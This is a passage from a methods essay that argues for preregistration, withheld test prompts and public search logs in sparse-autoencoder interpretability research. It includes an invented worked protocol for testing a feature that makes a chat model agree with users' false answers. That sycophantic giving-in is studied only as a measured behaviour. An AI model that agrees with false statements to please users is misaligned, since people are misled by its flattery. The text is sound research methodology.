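Leavitt and Morcos (2020) made a related argument in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They wrote that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and rarely said what result would prove an idea wrong. Their main example was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. Many of these maps barely changed when researchers randomized the network's weights, and many resembled the output of a simple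 edge detector. Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to turn their intuitions into hypotheses with clear null and alternative outcomes. They wrote before the atlases existed, and an atlas makes this advice harder to follow because a search returns a plausible candidate before the researcher has a hypothesis.

Even a small commitment made in advance can change how a paper describes its results. Joshi and colleagues had set a minimum level of agreement between their raters, so they had to report that the ratings of wording fell short of it. Without that minimum, they could easily have defended calling the agreement "moderate".

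### Registering before a release

Thompson and colleagues suggest a grace period for new datasets. The owner publishes a description of the data, other researchers register their analyses, and the owner then releases the files. Any analysis registered before the release is confirmatory on the strict definition. Weston and colleagues note that people who use long-running surveys can register analyses of waves that the survey team hasn't yet published.

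A laboratory could do the same with an atlas by announcing the model, layers, widths and training text a month before release. Nobody can register a feature by number before the dictionary is public, but someone who has found a flattery feature in an existing dictionary could predict that the new one, for the same model, will contain a feature that has a similar direction and also fires more when the model gives in. Directions in a new model aren't comparable, so the researcher would have to register the whole search procedure and the effect size it should find.

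The laboratory would have to run this itself. It needs no extra computing, but it does need a month's delay, which a company racing a competitor may not accept. The window also works only once, because after the release everyone is analysing public data again.

### Tests that the repository keeps back

A repository can also permanently withhold part of the data and test other people's claims on it. Weston and colleagues knew of no major data holder that did this systematically in 2019, though the Fragile Families Challenge had given researchers part of a survey with more than 10,000 variables and asked them to predict the rest. Baldwin and colleagues describe a version for a single study, in which an independent data manager releases perhaps 35% of the data for exploration and keeps the remainder for the test. Splitting the data reduces statistical power, because each part includes fewer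 people. Both parts also come from the same sample and share its peculiarities.

Low statistical power is much less of a problem with language models, because the repository's maintainers can write more prompts. Neuronpedia already runs models for its visitors and could keep a private set of conversations for common topics such as flattery, refusal and deception. A researcher would submit a feature number and a prediction, and the site would return the result without showing the prompts. For a 27-billion-parameter model, processing 10,000 prompts of 50 tokens should take one modern graphics processor a few minutes. People would spend more time writing varied prompts, checking their tags and periodically replacing the set. Each result reveals a little about the hidden prompts, so the site would also need to limit the number of queries, as other reusable holdouts do.

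Withheld prompts can't show whether a finding depends on one dictionary. To test this, the publisher could train a second dictionary with a different seed and keep it private. The server would look in it for the feature that most closely matches the submitted one and test that feature too. At the speed Korznikov and colleagues reported, training on as much text as the original Gemma Scope used would take one graphics processor about four days per layer, or about 100 days for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. A laboratory that has just trained hundreds of dictionaries can do this easily, but a volunteer group may not be able to.

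Keeping a dictionary secret is somewhat at odds with the purpose of an open atlas, but the publisher could release it after a year and train a new secret one. An outside body should probably run the tests, because a laboratory has an interest in claims about its own atlas passing them.

### A public record of searches

Scott and Kline (2019) propose in *Enabling Confirmatory Secondary Data Analysis by Logging Data Checkout* that repositories record who opened a dataset and when, as a library records loans. Researchers could then show that they wrote their plan before they accessed the data. Baldwin and colleagues want such records to cover individual variables, and mention a British twin study that gives researchers access to its data only after they preregister.

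Neuronpedia could offer registered users a dated list of the features they had opened and the searches they had run. This would require little more than storage, but users may not want rivals to see what they are working on, so the site might have to publish only totals. The larger problem is that anyone can download a dictionary and search it in private, so readers could use the list to confirm that someone had looked at a feature, but not to rule it out.

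A log of attempts could be complete only for a withheld test, because every attempt has to go through the server. Suppose the public log shows that researchers have submitted 40 features for flattery and that 3 passed at a significance threshold of 0.05. About 2 would be expected to pass by chance alone. A reader who saw only the three resulting papers would not know about the 37 failures and would think the evidence was much stronger.

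### One protocol from start to finish

The following study is invented, but a small team could run it. A researcher wants to find a feature that makes the chat version of Gemma 3 4B agree with false statements. In each conversation, a user gives a wrong answer to a question that the model can answer correctly, then asks whether that answer is right, yes or no. A reply of "yes" counts as giving in. Nobody has to judge the replies, so the researcher has several fewer choices to make about scoring.

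In the exploratory stage, the researcher freely searches one dictionary of 16,384 features. They try four wordings and three discovery scores, read twenty labels and ablate five features. The best candidate, feature 9,041, is labeled "excessive praise". Its activation is half a standard deviation higher when the model gives in, and ablating the feature cuts the share of "yes" answers from 40% to 28%. The researcher calculates no p-values at this stage but records everything tried.

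Next, the researcher rehearses the analysis by running the complete code on the exploratory data with the "yes" and "no" tags shuffled. Baldwin and colleagues recommend this kind of shuffling because it exposes practical problems, such as a feature that fires too rarely to test, without revealing any result.

**Register.** The plan goes into a public registry that doesn't allow deletions.

| Item | What the plan states |
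|---|---|
| Feature | Number 9,041, with the layer and the exact version of the dictionary |
| Label | "Excessive praise"; the main rivals are message length and exclamation marks |
| Association | Activation is more than 0.2 standard deviations higher when the model gives in; expected value 0.35 |
| Effect | Removing the feature lowers the share of "yes" answers by at least 5 percentage points |
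| Null models | 99 random features that are active on the same conversations, scaled so that each removal is equally large; the drop must exceed at least 95 of theirs |
| Second dictionary | New training seed; the counterpart is the closest feature with encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 |
| Number of tests | Four (association and effect, in two dictionaries), each at 0.05; all must pass |
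| Stopping rule | 1,000 matched pairs of conversations, or 5,000 conversations in total |
| History | Four wordings, three scores, twenty labels, five ablations |

The expected difference is 0.35 rather than 0.5 because the winning feature's score is probably inflated. Each matched pair contains one "yes" and one "no" conversation of similar length with the same number of exclamation marks, which controls for both rival explanations. The stopping rule depends on the model's answers and the matching, not on the feature's activation, so it can't favour the hypothesis.

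The four tests don't need a stricter threshold than a single test would, because the claim stands only if all four pass. If the claim is false, at least one of its four parts is false, and that part has at most a 5% chance of passing. A researcher who wanted to report whichever parts passed would need a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125.

This rule reduces statistical power. With 1,000 pairs, a test of whether the difference exceeds 0.2 has about 96% power if the true value is 0.35. If all four tests had 95% power and were independent, a true claim would pass them all only 81% of the time.

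A colleague who doesn't know which feature is under test writes the new conversations, on topics the exploration didn't cover. Before the registration, the colleague publishes a hash of the file, a short code that would change if anyone edited the text. The researcher then runs the registered code once. The tests require about a million short runs of the model, which one graphics processor should finish within a few hours. Training the second dictionary takes longer, probably a day or more.

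Baldwin and colleagues advise researchers to write down in advance how they will interpret each possible result. If only the association test passes, the feature accompanies giving in, but nobody has shown that it contributes (though backup routes may have hidden an effect). If the tests pass in the first dictionary but the second has no counterpart, the finding is only about the first dictionary. An effect that beats the random features but comes to only 2 percentage points is real but too small to support the claim. If every test fails, the researcher posts that result in the registry so the next team doesn't have to repeat the work.

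### Objections

The field's value lies in exploration, which the protocol above allows and even depends on. Many findings about language models began as surprises, and some researchers fear that requiring a hypothesis would discourage people from exploring. Vaccaro argues that a surprise gains credibility if its discoverer calls it exploratory and then confirms it in a registered follow-up.

Thompson and colleagues also consider the more radical option of treating all analysis of open data as exploratory. The problem of many teams testing the same data then disappears, because no team claims to be testing a hypothesis. Weston and colleagues would support this by leaving p-values out of exploratory reports. This would suit most atlas papers, but some findings are used in safety decisions, such as suppressing a feature to prevent harmful output, and those findings need a real test.

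Peeking at the data before registering a plan is undetectable, which is a serious problem for a fixed dataset. Baldwin and colleagues cite a study of 323 clinical trials in which 45 were registered only after the trial ended, and a public dictionary makes that kind of cheating even easier. But if a researcher secretly tries a feature on a thousand prompts before registering it, a test on new prompts is still fair. The researcher has only explored more than they disclosed. Peeking does damage only if the researcher sees the test prompts, so keeping those private protects the result far better than the plan's registration date does.

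Even when test prompts are withheld, someone can register twenty features separately and publish only the one that passes. Readers can detect this only if the registry keeps the failures visible.

**Anyone can rerun the experiment.** Vaccaro quotes economists who doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Others think shared code is enough. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a result that works, and that shared code shows only the final version. The reply is right about reruns on the original prompts, which would reproduce a chance result. It is weaker when other people test a published claim on their own prompts, because that would expose most false positives. Somebody has to run that test, though, and the original researcher is already set up to do it.

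Van den Akker and colleagues found that preregistered papers in psychology did not take longer to publish, which is some evidence against the concern that preregistration would slow a fast-moving field. They also found that these papers had larger samples and more often explained their sample size with a power analysis. Preregistration like that in the invented study might add a week to a project. Registered reports are harder to use in this field because a journal may need months to review a plan, and the model could be out of date by then.

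A registry without review would avoid the delay, but that form of preregistration has the weakest evidence behind it. Wiseman and Watt suggest small registries for individual specialties, run by people who know the methods and can spot a vague plan. For atlas research, software could do much of that checking by rejecting plans that leave out the number of tests or the null model. A reviewer would then only have to judge whether the comparison is a good one.
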